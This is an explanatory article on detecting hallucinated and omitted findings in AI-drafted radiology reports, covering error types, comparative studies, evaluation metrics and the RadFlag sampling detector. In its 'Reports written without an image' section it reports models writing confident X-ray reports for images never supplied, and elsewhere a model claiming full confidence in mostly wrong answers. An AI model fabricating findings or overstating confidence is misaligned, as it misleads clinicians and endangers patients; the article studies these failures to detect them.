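# Detecting hallucinated findings in AI-generated radiology reports

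## How AI models draft radiology reports and where the drafts go wrong

A radiology report is a radiologist's written interpretation of a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or CT scan. The doctor who ordered the examination often decides on treatment from the report without opening the image. Researchers and companies have built AI models that draft reports from these images for a radiologist to check. Some drafts state findings that the image does not support (hallucinated findings), and some leave out findings that it shows (omitted findings). Detection methods try to identify the statements or whole drafts most likely to contain these errors. Much of the research concerns chest X-rays, partly because large public collections such as MIMIC-CXR pair the images with radiologists' reports.

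### From image to text

A typical report opens with the reason for the examination and a note of any earlier studies available for comparison. The findings section comes next. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a detailed account of what the radiologist observes, normal or abnormal. The section covers signs of disease, masses, fractures and devices such as tubes and catheters, with their location, their severity where that applies, and any change since the last examination. The report ends with the impression, which gives the few conclusions that matter most for the patient's care. A finding is a single claim about what the image shows or does not show, such as "small left pleural effusion" (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) or "no pneumothorax" (no air in that same space).

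The models that write drafts are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Most have three parts. An image encoder cuts the X-ray into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. An alignment layer, or projector, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted image together with a written prompt and produces the report one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the input for the next step. The probability of a whole report is therefore a product:

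p(report) = p(token 1 | image, prompt) × p(token 2 | token 1, image, prompt) × …

The model predicts each token from the image, the prompt and the words already written, all in the same calculation, and no step in this procedure compares a finished sentence with the image. Training determines how much weight each input gets. The model learns to predict the next token in reports that radiologists wrote, so when a sentence is easy to guess from other reports, the image adds little to the prediction.

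*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that answer questions about images. It shows that the gap in training loss between the best possible model that uses the image and the best possible model that ignores it equals I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If most answers follow from the question, the gap is close to zero and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. The theorem covers only idealised models that answer questions, but report text is also highly repetitive, so training probably does little to stop drafting models from ignoring the image too.

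### Seven errors in one draft

Suppose a patient on a ventilator has a single frontal chest X-ray, and the model receives no earlier study. The image shows a breathing tube whose tip has slipped into the right main bronchus, a moderate pleural effusion on the right, a small pneumothorax on the left, a markedly enlarged heart and a 12 mm nodule in the right upper lung. The model writes:

> Endotracheal tube tip 4 cm above the carina. Moderate left pleural effusion, unchanged from the previous examination. Consolidation in the left lower lobe. No pneumothorax. Heart mildly enlarged. Impression: left lower lobe pneumonia, stable left effusion.

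(The carina is the point where the windpipe divides, and consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus.)

| Kind of error | Draft | Image | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | Consolidation in the left lower lobe | No consolidation | Antibiotics for a pneumonia the patient does not have, while the real cause of illness waits |
| Omitted finding | No mention of a nodule | 12 mm nodule, right upper lung | A possible cancer gets no follow-up scan |
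| False negation | "No pneumothorax" | Small left pneumothorax | On a ventilator the trapped air can grow and compress the heart and lungs |
| Wrong side | Left effusion | Right effusion | A drain on the wrong side, unless someone checks with ultrasound first |
| Wrong severity | Heart mildly enlarged | Markedly enlarged | Heart failure, or fluid around the heart, goes uninvestigated |
| Wrong device position | Tube 4 cm above the carina | Tube in the right main bronchus | The left lung gets little air and may collapse |
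| Invented prior-exam reference | Effusion "unchanged" | No earlier study supplied | A new effusion passes for an old, stable one |

A false negation is also an omitted finding, since the pneumothorax goes unreported either way. It is arguably worse than a simple omission, because it explicitly rules out a pneumothorax instead of leaving the question open. Wang and Li (2026) point out in *HalluCXR* that the opposite mistake, an invented pneumothorax, could lead to an unnecessary chest tube. The effusion sentence contains two errors and one correct claim, the size, so flagging the whole sentence would leave the radiologist to work out which parts are wrong.

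Invented references to prior exams come from patterns in the training text. Radiologists routinely compare images with earlier studies, so their reports are full of words like "unchanged" and "improved", and a model given only one image can reproduce those words without an earlier study to compare. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites work that cut such references 4.8-fold with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts.

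### How often drafts go wrong

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared five drafting models with radiologists on the same patients. The sample was 478 adults who came to the emergency department of a large Korean hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Each model received only the frontal X-ray. Three thoracic radiologists, blind to the source, rated all six reports on every patient, giving 1,434 ratings per source. They used RADPEER, a peer-review scale from the American College of Radiology. A score of 2b means a clinically significant but understandable miss, and 3b means a clinically significant and unacceptable one.

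| Source of report | RADPEER 3b | RADPEER 2b or 3b | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 11.0% |

The last column (1,425 ratings per source, after excluding three patients) defines hallucination narrowly, as information that nobody could derive from one frontal X-ray, such as a mention of a lateral view, the patient's history, an earlier study or a measurement. A consolidation invented on a clear lung is a false positive and counts in the other columns. The CT scans give an idea of how much the narrow definition leaves out. MedGemma's reports described a pleural effusion in 69 (25%) of the 276 patients who had none on CT, while its hallucination rate was 5.4%. MAIRA-2's rate of 17.4%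 may partly reflect the set-up, since Microsoft built that model to use earlier images and reports, and here it had neither.

AIRead scored better than the radiologists on both RADPEER measures, but the comparison calls for some caution. At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, the company behind AIRead. For part of the study period, the hospital's specialists were also covering extra emergency shifts during a doctors' strike. The median radiologist report was five words long, so raters could count many unmentioned findings as missed.

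Nine of the 478 patients had a pneumothorax on CT. Lingshu's reports missed all nine but were still right about pneumothorax for 467 patients, because "no pneumothorax" is nearly always true. During training, the image does little to help a model predict such a predictable sentence.

A model trained on far more data comes closer to matching radiologists. Sharma and colleagues, at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, trained MAIRA-X on 3.1 million chest X-ray studies. Nine radiologists then reviewed reports on 600 other studies, with three reviewers for each study. They found at least one critical error in 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the original reports, and at least one omission in 12.7% of the AI reports and 8.0% of the originals. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, on patients from the institution that supplied the training data. Tubes and catheters accounted for 31% of the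 errors in the AI reports, and the model was clearly worse than the original reports on misplaced devices, which are rare in its training data. Reviewers also often disagreed. In over 80% of cases, only one of the three had marked the sentence or omission.

General-purpose models look far worse in Wang and Li's benchmark, though the counting is also stricter. They ran six models on 856 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with three prompts each, for 15,408 outputs. One prompt asked for a description of all findings, one asked a yes-or-no question about a single finding, and one asked for a differential diagnosis. No model in the set is a dedicated report drafter, and BiomedCLIP does not write prose at all but matches the image against a list of labels. The benchmark sorts errors into eight types:

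- fabrication of a finding
- omission
- spatial error, such as the wrong side
- distorted severity
- faulty clinical reasoning
- generic template text
- self-contradiction
- invented detail

Each error also gets a severity level: 1 for no clinical impact, 2 for unnecessary follow-up, and 3 for wrong treatment or a missed finding.

| Model | Any error, all prompts | Any error, "describe all findings" | Severity-3 error, all prompts |
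|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 79.1% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 81.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 86.9% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 95.7% | 43.0% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 97.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 83.2% | 80.2% |

Only the middle column resembles report drafting. The first two columns come from a keyword detector that compares each output with twelve disease labels, which software had extracted from the radiologist's report. An output is counted if it wrongly includes or omits even one label, which explains much of the difference from the Korean percentages. The twelve labels do not cover devices, so a misplaced tube would not be counted. The most informative figures come from the 153 X-rays with no positive disease label, where the detector can count only invented findings. Gemini 3 Flash erred in 89.1% of its outputs on these X-rays and GPT-5.1 in 54.0%.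 Salehi and colleagues quote a hallucination rate of 8–15% for radiology models in general, but they add that the range combines studies that counted differently.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

For five of the six models, the figures in the severity-3 column come from a second detector, a language model that compared each output with the radiologist's report on the same image (the reference report) and judged the errors. GPT-5.1's figure comes from the keyword method. Wang and Li compared the language model's judgments with human annotations of 210 outputs, and the resulting counts are useful for defining the usual measures of a detector.

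| | Annotators found an error | Annotators found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reported an error | 171 | 34 |
| Judge reported none | 1 | 4 |

Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, here 171 of 205 (83.4%). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the detector catches, here 171 of 172 (99.4%). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.907.

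The right-hand column shows why these three high numbers are not reassuring. The annotators found only 38 outputs without errors, and the judge marked just four of those as error-free. A judge that reported an error in every output would have a precision of 81.9%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.901. The real judge's severity ratings were within one level of the human ratings in 97.1% of cases, but on a three-level scale only a disagreement between 1 and 3 falls outside that range. The keyword detector did better against 250 annotated outputs (precision 97.6%, recall 94.3%), so the any-error rates are more reliable than the severe-error rates. The annotators were two of the paper's co-authors, with training in clinical informatics.

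Most detectors produce an uncertainty score and flag anything above a chosen threshold. Precision and recall describe a detector at one threshold, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes its performance across all of them. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct statement, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect detector. Wang and Li tried a crude score, the length of the output in characters, and got an AUROC of 0.782. This means that an output with an error was longer than one without an error about 78% of the time. A threshold of 745 characters caught 68.7% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the clean ones.

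The AUROC of 0.782 overstates how well the method works. The two open-ended kinds of prompt produce longer outputs and more errors than the yes-or-no question, so length partly reflects which prompt the model received. Among the "describe all findings" outputs alone, the AUROC drops to 0.645, and among the yes-or-no answers it is 0.449, slightly worse than chance. AUROC also doesn't account for how common errors are, which strongly affects precision. With roughly 72% of outputs faulty, as in HalluCXR, about 94% of the flags at 745 characters would be correct. If only 5% were faulty, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would leave about 25% of the flags correct.

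### Reports written without an image

Models can confidently describe images they never received, which is a deeper problem than verbosity for a detector that works from a draft's text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models described the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. They call this behaviour a mirage and distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to its description of an image it did receive.

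In one example, GPT-5 wrote a complete chest X-ray report when asked to interpret a film that did not exist. The findings were a normal heart, clear lungs, no effusion and no visible pneumothorax, and the impression was no acute abnormality. Every sentence would have been correct for a healthy patient. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of absent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common individual answers, but diseases outnumbered them in total, and alarming ones such as heart attack and melanoma came up often. In a hospital, a model could invent a report in the same way after a failed upload, and nothing in the draft would show that the image was missing.

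The exact rates are uncertain. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and gave it only the response. Ahmed and colleagues tested the same design with a smaller model against human labels for 420 responses. Its recall was 96% but its precision was only 48%, so it overestimated the rate. The overestimate may be smaller in Asadi's results, because Ahmed's test included wrong images as well as blank ones, which makes judging harder. Ahmed and colleagues also used their own judge, which received a caption of the image actually shown. They measured rates of 45–88% for ten open models given a blank or wrong image, but this judge also overestimated the rate.

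### Three levels of access

The available detection methods depend on how much access the detector has to the drafting model. At the first level, it has only the output text, which may be all that a hospital gets from a closed commercial product. The operator can still measure a draft's length, request several drafts for the same image and compare them, or remove the image and see whether the draft changes, a check that Asadi and colleagues propose. Asking the model how confident it is works badly. In HalluCXR, Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained errors.

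The second level adds the token probabilities. In the invented draft above, the language model might have given "left" a probability of 0.52 and "right" 0.45 when it placed the effusion on the wrong side. The printed report shows only "left", so its reader can't see that the choice was close. Only some commercial interfaces return these probabilities, and a low one can reflect either uncertainty about the patient's condition or merely a choice between "small" and "tiny".

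At the third level, the detector uses the model's internal activations, the vectors that each layer computes while predicting the next token. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) record a model's answer to a question with the image and again without it, then compare the two to label the first answer as mirage-like or not. They train a probe, a classifier that takes the activations as input, to predict this label. They acknowledge that the label is a proxy, since an answer alone doesn't show whether the image influenced it.

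Reading a model's activations requires its weights or the cooperation of whoever holds them. Four of the five models in Lim and colleagues' comparison are open-source, so a hospital or research group could build a detector for them at any of the three levels. The fifth, AIRead, had the lowest error rates but is not open-source, so an outside detector for its drafts could use only what the company chooses to return.

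## Measuring errors against a radiologist's report

Developers need thousands of findings already marked right or wrong to train or test a detector. Few can pay radiologists to reread that many images, so nearly all compare each AI draft with the reference report, which a radiologist wrote during ordinary work. They usually do this with software. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for chest X-ray drafting models, lists RadGraph F1, RadCliQ and GREEN among its metrics. A simpler tool, CheXbert, reduces each report to a short list of labels.

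### CheXbert: fourteen labels

Twelve of CheXbert's 14 labels are abnormalities such as pneumothorax or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The other two are "Support Devices" and "No Finding". Every label except "No Finding" can be positive, negative, uncertain, or blank if the report does not mention it. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) started from a language model and trained it on labels that an older rule-based program had assigned to about 190,000 reports. They then trained it further on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, adding reworded copies made by translating the text into German and back. On 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert reached an average F1 of 0.798, against 0.805 for a radiologist. CheXbert's F1 ranged from 0.94 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) to 0.53 for "Pleural Other".

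Researchers score a draft by running CheXbert on it and on the radiologist's report, then comparing the labels. According to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, papers typically report either F1-14, which uses every label, or F1-5, which uses only atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion.

Accurate labels would reveal three of the seven errors in the ventilated patient's draft: the invented consolidation, the missing nodule and the false "no pneumothorax". They would miss the other four, since they don't record which side an effusion is on, how enlarged the heart is, whether a tube is misplaced or how the findings compare with earlier studies. F1-5 would register only the consolidation, because it leaves out lung lesions and pneumothorax.

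CheXbert may also work less well on reports from other hospitals. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a drafting model whose developers built their own labeller because CheXbert's performance varied on their data.

### RadGraph: entities and relations

*RadGraph* keeps more of the report's detail. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had radiologists mark up 500 reports and trained a parser on them. The parser picks out entities, which are words or short phrases, and labels each one as anatomy or as an observation that is definitely present, uncertain, or definitely absent. It also links entities with three relations. "Located at" links an observation to a body part, "modify" links a describing word to the word it describes, and "suggestive of" links one observation to another that the radiologist infers from it.

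Here is a reference of two sentences and a draft of the same length:

> Reference: Small right pleural effusion. Probable left basilar atelectasis.
>
> Draft: Small left pleural effusion. Right basilar atelectasis.

("Basilar" means at the base of the lung.) A parser that makes no mistakes would extract these pairs of entity and label:

| Entity | Label in the reference | Label in the draft | Match |
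|---|---|---|---|
| small | present | present | yes |
| right | anatomy | anatomy | yes |
| left | anatomy | anatomy | yes |
| pleural | anatomy | anatomy | yes |
| effusion | present | present | yes |
| basilar | anatomy | anatomy | yes |
| atelectasis | uncertain | present | no |

Entity precision is the share of the draft's pairs that also occur in the reference, and entity recall is the share of the reference's pairs that also occur in the draft. Both are 6/7, or 86%. The only mismatch comes from the missing "probable". The draft puts both findings on the wrong side, but "left" and "right" still match because both words occur in both reports. If the draft had included "probable", its precision and recall would have been 100%.

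The full RadGraph F1 score partly corrects this. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes it as the average of the F1 for entities and the F1 for relations, where a relation matches only if its type and both of its entities match. Two of the five relations in each report above match ("small" modifies "effusion", and "effusion" is located at "pleural"), so the relation F1 is 0.40 and the overall score is 0.63.

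Suppose the draft had been correct but had said "probable atelectasis at the left base". "Base" does not match "basilar", so the entity precision would again be 86%. Three relations would match, and the overall score would be 0.73, only 0.10 higher than for the draft with both sides wrong. In practice, the parser also makes errors, especially on relations, the part of the score that can reflect a swapped side. On reports from two hospitals, its F1 was 0.94 and 0.91 for entities but only 0.82 and 0.73 for relations.

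### RadCliQ and GREEN

RadCliQ combines several scores into a single number intended to match the error counts of radiologists, so lower is better. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, it has four inputs:

- BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share
- BERTScore, which compares the vectors that a language model assigns to their words
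- the similarity between CheXbert's internal vectors for the two reports
- RadGraph F1

Published descriptions differ, and the review *Faithful AI in Medicine* mentions only BLEU and RadGraph F1. Either way, a radiologist cannot tell which sentence is wrong from a single number for the whole report.

GREEN lists the errors. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, gave GPT-4 100,000 pairs of reports and asked it to count the differences, then trained a smaller open model on its answers. The model reads a reference and a draft and counts six types of error:

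- a finding that the reference does not contain
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison with an earlier study

It sorts each error as clinically significant or insignificant, and the score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

or zero if nothing matches. A draft with four matched findings and two significant errors scores 0.67. An invented finding that the model considers insignificant costs nothing. GREEN had particular trouble with location. Its counts of significant location errors differed from the radiologists' average by 0.21 per report, while the six individual radiologists differed from it by 0.13 to 0.16.

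RadGraph and GREEN can also compare several drafts of one image with each other, which requires no reference report.

### RadMatch: one finding at a time

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) splits both reports into single findings before comparing them. A language model reads each report separately and lists its findings, including normal ones. For each finding, it records the side, any measurement, any change since an earlier study, and the urgency: critical, urgent, notable or routine. The model then pairs findings that concern the same structure and the same abnormality, even if they contradict each other. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form a pair and count as one error, whereas a cruder method would count two, an omission and a hallucination. Fixed rules then compare attributes such as presence and side, and the model grades the rest, including severity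 and certainty. The main score is the number of errors on findings rated above routine.

In the paper's example, a doctor orders a CT scan to look for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The draft doesn't mention embolism, says there is no edema when the reference reports one, and adds a pneumonia. RadMatch counts these as three significant errors. Omitting "no pulmonary embolism" is critical because it leaves the doctor's question unanswered.

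To test RadMatch, Corbière and colleagues built a set of 300 CT reports called MetricEval-BodyCT. They started with 100 real reports, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis, and had a language model rewrite each one three times, inserting between zero and seven errors per version. Two radiologists from a board-certified panel of four then compared each version with the original, without knowing which errors the model had inserted. They logged 1,582 errors, of which 57% were hallucinations, 14% concerned certainty and 9% were omissions. The mix depends partly on what the model inserted, so the 57% does not estimate how often real drafting models hallucinate.

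The researchers had intended every inserted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged that way. They rated 71% of the hallucinations insignificant, which Corbière and colleagues attributed to added findings often being benign. However, they also rated 71% of all logged errors insignificant, so hallucinations were about as serious as the other errors.

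The usual measure of agreement between a score and radiologists is Kendall's tau. It takes pairs of reports and checks whether the score and the radiologist rank them in the same order. A tau of 1 means they always do, and 0 means the score is no better than chance. Corbière and colleagues give these values:

| Score | ReXVal: chest X-ray, all errors | RadEvalExpert: chest X-ray, significant errors | MetricEval-BodyCT: CT, significant errors |
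|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | not given | 0.40 |

The older scores agree fairly well with radiologists' error counts only on ReXVal, where the "drafts" are reports on other patients and the counts include trivial errors. On RadEvalExpert, where models wrote the drafts, RadGraph F1 is almost uninformative about significant errors. This is a serious problem for any detector whose developers treat RadGraph F1 as ground truth.

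RadMatch's developers ran the tests in which it leads, and part of that lead comes from identifying which patients' reports contain more errors. When the developers compared only drafts for the same patient on RadEvalExpert, RadMatch's advantage over CRIMSON, another metric that uses a language model, shrank from 0.27 to 0.10. GREEN's weaker result on ReXVal is largely due to its formula, since a simple count of the errors it lists also reaches 0.79.

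RadMatch's accuracy does not seem to come from splitting reports into findings. The researchers prompted the same language model to count significant errors in a single step, and its agreement with radiologists was about as good on significant CT errors (0.42) and better on all CT errors (0.66, against 0.53 for RadMatch). The main benefit of splitting is that a person can check each decision. Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies and agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were errors, but they kept only 75 of its 100 "significant" ratings. They saw each RadMatch decision before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement.

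On the CT reports, the radiologists agreed with each other at a tau of 0.69 on all errors but only 0.40 on significant ones. Their weaker agreement on significance also limits any test of whether the errors a detector flags are serious.

### Entailment labels from a language model

A detector that flags sentences needs a label for each sentence. Researchers often get these labels by asking a language model whether the reference entails the sentence, meaning that the reference supports it. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, gave GPT-4 written rules for three possible answers:

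- **Completely entailed:** the report confirms the sentence. "Bilateral atelectasis" supports "atelectasis in the left lung".
- **Partially entailed:** the sentence is close but differs in a detail such as severity or location, for example "mild cardiomegaly" when the report says "moderate".
- **Not entailed:** the report contradicts the sentence or does not mention an abnormality that the sentence states.

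A draft counted as correct only if its reference entailed it completely, and anything else counted as a hallucination. A radiologist, a senior resident in internal medicine and a third clinician then labelled 547 sentences as entailed or not.

| | Clinicians: entailed | Clinicians: not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: entailed | 279 | 47 |
| GPT-4: not entailed | 42 | 179 |

GPT-4's labels matched the clinicians' on 458 of the 547 sentences (84%). GPT-4 labelled 221 sentences as hallucinations, but the clinicians considered 42 of these (19%) supported. It also failed to flag 47 of the 226 sentences that the clinicians considered unsupported.

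Wrong labels make a good detector look worse than it is. Imagine a perfect detector that flags exactly the 226 sentences the clinicians rejected. Measured against GPT-4's labels, its precision would be 79% (179 of 226) and its recall 81% (179 of 221). AUROC shrinks in a similar way. If the detector's mistakes have nothing to do with GPT-4's, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (0.81 − 0.14) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

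Here 0.81 is the share of sentences GPT-4 labeled "not entailed" that the clinicians also rejected (179 of 221), and 0.14 is the share of sentences it labeled "entailed" that they rejected (47 of 326). On labels of this quality, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.70, and a perfect one about 0.83. A score above that would suggest that the detector makes some of the same mistakes as GPT-4.

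RadFlag's detector and its evaluation may make the same mistakes because both use GPT-4. The detector uses it to compare a draft report with other drafts for the same image, and the researchers then use it with nearly the same rules to decide which flags are correct. If GPT-4 misreads a phrase both times, a wrong flag can be counted as correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such correlated errors could inflate their results. An independent judge, or clinicians' labels on the test set, would reduce the problem.

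### When the reference is incomplete or wrong

The clinicians in the RadFlag study judged sentences against the reference report, so the 84% does not measure errors in the reference itself. Those errors affect the labels no matter how good the judge is.

Radiologists do not list every normal finding, so a draft may say "no pneumothorax" when the reference never mentions one. RadGraph then finds an entity in the draft that the reference lacks, which lowers precision. GPT-4, following Zhang and colleagues' rules, does not count the sentence as an error, because Zhang and colleagues assume that radiologists report every abnormality they see. RadMatch does not count it as an error either.

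The choice of rule matters a great deal. On 208 test images, GPT-4 classified 63% of the sentences in drafts from the model MedVersa as supported, while the average RadGraph entity precision was 38%. Differences in wording probably account for part of that gap. Treating anything the report doesn't mention as normal is more sensible, but if the radiologist overlooked a small pneumothorax, the draft's false "no pneumothorax" counts as correct.

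**True findings that the radiologist left out.** A detector's developers will count a correct finding as a hallucination if the radiologist left it out of the report. The omissions in Sharma and colleagues' original reports and the very short reports in Lim and colleagues' study suggest that this happens. Corbière and colleagues describe a CT draft that mentions a catheter running into the stomach of an intubated patient. RadMatch counts this as an error because the reference report does not mention the catheter, but it may well have been there.

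Such omissions from radiologists' reports could in principle make drafting models look far worse than they are. Corbière and colleagues compared CT models with a fixed normal report, written without looking at any image, and 38 of 41 runs had significantly more serious errors than the fixed report. On two of the four CT datasets, between 43% and 69% of the best run's unsupported claims would have to be harmless or true for that run to match the fixed report. Radiologists seem unlikely to have left out that much.

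A radiologist comparing today's X-ray with last week's may write "heart size is unchanged". A model with only today's image can correctly write "heart size is normal", but Zhang and colleagues' rules classify that pair as a partial entailment, which counts as a hallucination when labelling against the reference. To limit this problem, they chose reports with few or no references to earlier studies, so their results may not apply to hospital wards where patients have an X-ray every day. GREEN's list of errors includes missing comparisons, which a model without the earlier image could only supply by guessing.

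Radiologists often hedge with "possible", "probable" or "cannot exclude". In 220,763 MIMIC-CXR reports, RadGraph's parser labelled about 8% of observations as uncertain. The uncertain label is also its least reliable, with an F1 of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR, while the other three score above 0.92. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a radiologist labelled the osteopenia (low bone density) in "with suggestion of osteopenia" as present, but the parser labelled it as uncertain. RadGraph's matching is also crude, because a draft that states atelectasis as a fact gets no credit for that entity whether the reference says "probable atelectasis" or "no atelectasis".

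RadMatch grades certainty separately and treats any hedge on a critical finding as a serious error, because writing "possible tension pneumothorax" might delay treatment. Zhang and colleagues' rules for GPT-4 cover severity, location, devices and earlier studies but not hedging, so GPT-4 has no rule for whether "possible pneumonia" supports "pneumonia". In the CT reports, radiologists' counts of certainty errors agreed less closely (a tau of 0.59) than their counts of hallucinations (0.82). None of the four automatic metrics that Corbière and colleagues tested against the radiologists' counts of certainty errors had a tau above 0.09, although they tested each metric's overall score and not a separate count of certainty errors.

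## Scoring each sentence by agreement among repeated drafts

A hospital can check a new draft before a radiologist has written a reference report by running the drafting model several times on the same image and comparing the results. If the first draft describes a consolidation and most of the others don't, the finding was probably a guess, and the sentence is suspect. This method requires only the model's text output and control over its temperature setting.

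Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. In the ventilated patient's draft, the model gave "left" a probability of 0.52 and "right" 0.45. At a temperature of 1, about 52% of drafts would therefore put the effusion on the left. At 0.1, the share rises to about 81%, so it is mostly impossible to tell from low-temperature drafts how close the two probabilities were.

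### One finding, many wordings

A detector with access to token probabilities could read the 0.52 without any sampling, but most token choices are about wording. A model that assigns nearly all its probability to a small left effusion might write "small left pleural effusion", "trace left effusion" or "blunting of the left costophrenic angle" (the corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall, where fluid collects first). If it divides that probability evenly, each wording gets about a third, and a false finding with only one stock phrase can score higher. Sampling avoids this if the detector compares the drafts by meaning, because all three wordings then count towards the same finding.

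Zhang and colleagues scored 197 MedVersa drafts by the average negative log probability of their tokens and by their average entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Neither score separated good drafts from bad ones well. The 54 drafts with the highest average entropy averaged 3.2 hallucinated sentences, compared with 2.5 for the rest.

### RadFlag step by step

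Zhang and colleagues' detector, RadFlag, works on one sentence at a time:

1. The drafting model writes one draft at a temperature of 0.1. This is the draft that a radiologist would see.
2. The model writes ten more reports on the same image at a higher temperature, 0.5 for MedVersa and 5.0 for a second model, RaDialog. The researchers picked these values by reading outputs at several settings and looking for reports that varied but still read like reports.
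3. GPT-4 receives one sentence from the draft together with the ten samples. It sorts the samples into those that entail the sentence completely, partially or not at all.
4. The sentence's score is the number of samples that entail it completely or partially, from 0 to 10.
5. The software flags the sentence if the score is below a threshold, which is six for MedVersa and four for RaDialog. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds on 300 other reports so that few correct sentences would get a flag.

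Partial support counts because models at high temperatures often get small details wrong that they get right at low temperatures. In one case, a draft correctly placed the tip of a breathing tube 2.5 inches above the carina, while a sample put it at 3.5 inches. Counting that sample as disagreement would make a correct sentence more likely to be flagged.

If a sentence reports a normal finding, RadFlag counts samples that don't mention it as support, as in the comparison with the reference report. For example, a sample that doesn't mention pneumothorax supports "no pneumothorax". Without this rule, RadFlag would flag a correct sentence about normal bones whenever most samples didn't mention bones.

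Both rules protect correct sentences, but they also protect some kinds of error. Suppose GPT-4 sorted ten samples for the ventilated patient like this:

| Sentence in the draft | Complete | Partial | None | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation in the left lower lobe | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | yes |
| Moderate left pleural effusion, unchanged | 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 | no |
| Heart mildly enlarged | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 | no |
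| Endotracheal tube tip 4 cm above the carina | 3 | 6 | 1 | 9 | no |
| No pneumothorax | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 | no |

All five sentences contain an error, but RadFlag flags only the consolidation. Several samples put the effusion on the right, so sampling did reveal the model's uncertainty about the side. However, a sentence that differs from a sample in side or severity, or that invents a comparison with an earlier study, is still partially entailed, and the score counts partial entailment as support. RadFlag would flag the false "no pneumothorax" only if at least five of the ten samples reported a pneumothorax.

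### How often the flags are right

Zhang and colleagues tested RadFlag on 208 images, using GPT-4's comparison with the reference report to decide which sentences were hallucinated.

| | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the drafts | 1,428 | 1,355 |
| Hallucinated sentences | 522 (37%) | 644 (48%) |
| Flagged sentences | 201 | 214 |
| Flags that were right | 147 (73%) | 153 (71%) |
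| Hallucinated sentences flagged | 28% | 24% |
| Correct sentences flagged | 6% | 9% |
| Hallucinated share of unflagged sentences | 31% | 43% |

Flags placed at random would have been right 37% of the time for MedVersa and 48% for RaDialog. RadFlag's flags are therefore informative, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a sentence is correct. Almost one in three of MedVersa's unflagged sentences still contained an error, as graded by GPT-4.

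Some of the missed errors result from the scoring rules. Partial entailment counts as support when a sentence is compared with the samples, but as a hallucination when it is compared with the reference report. RadFlag can therefore miss a sentence that gets the severity of a finding wrong, because samples that give a different severity still count as support. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the missed errors are of this kind.

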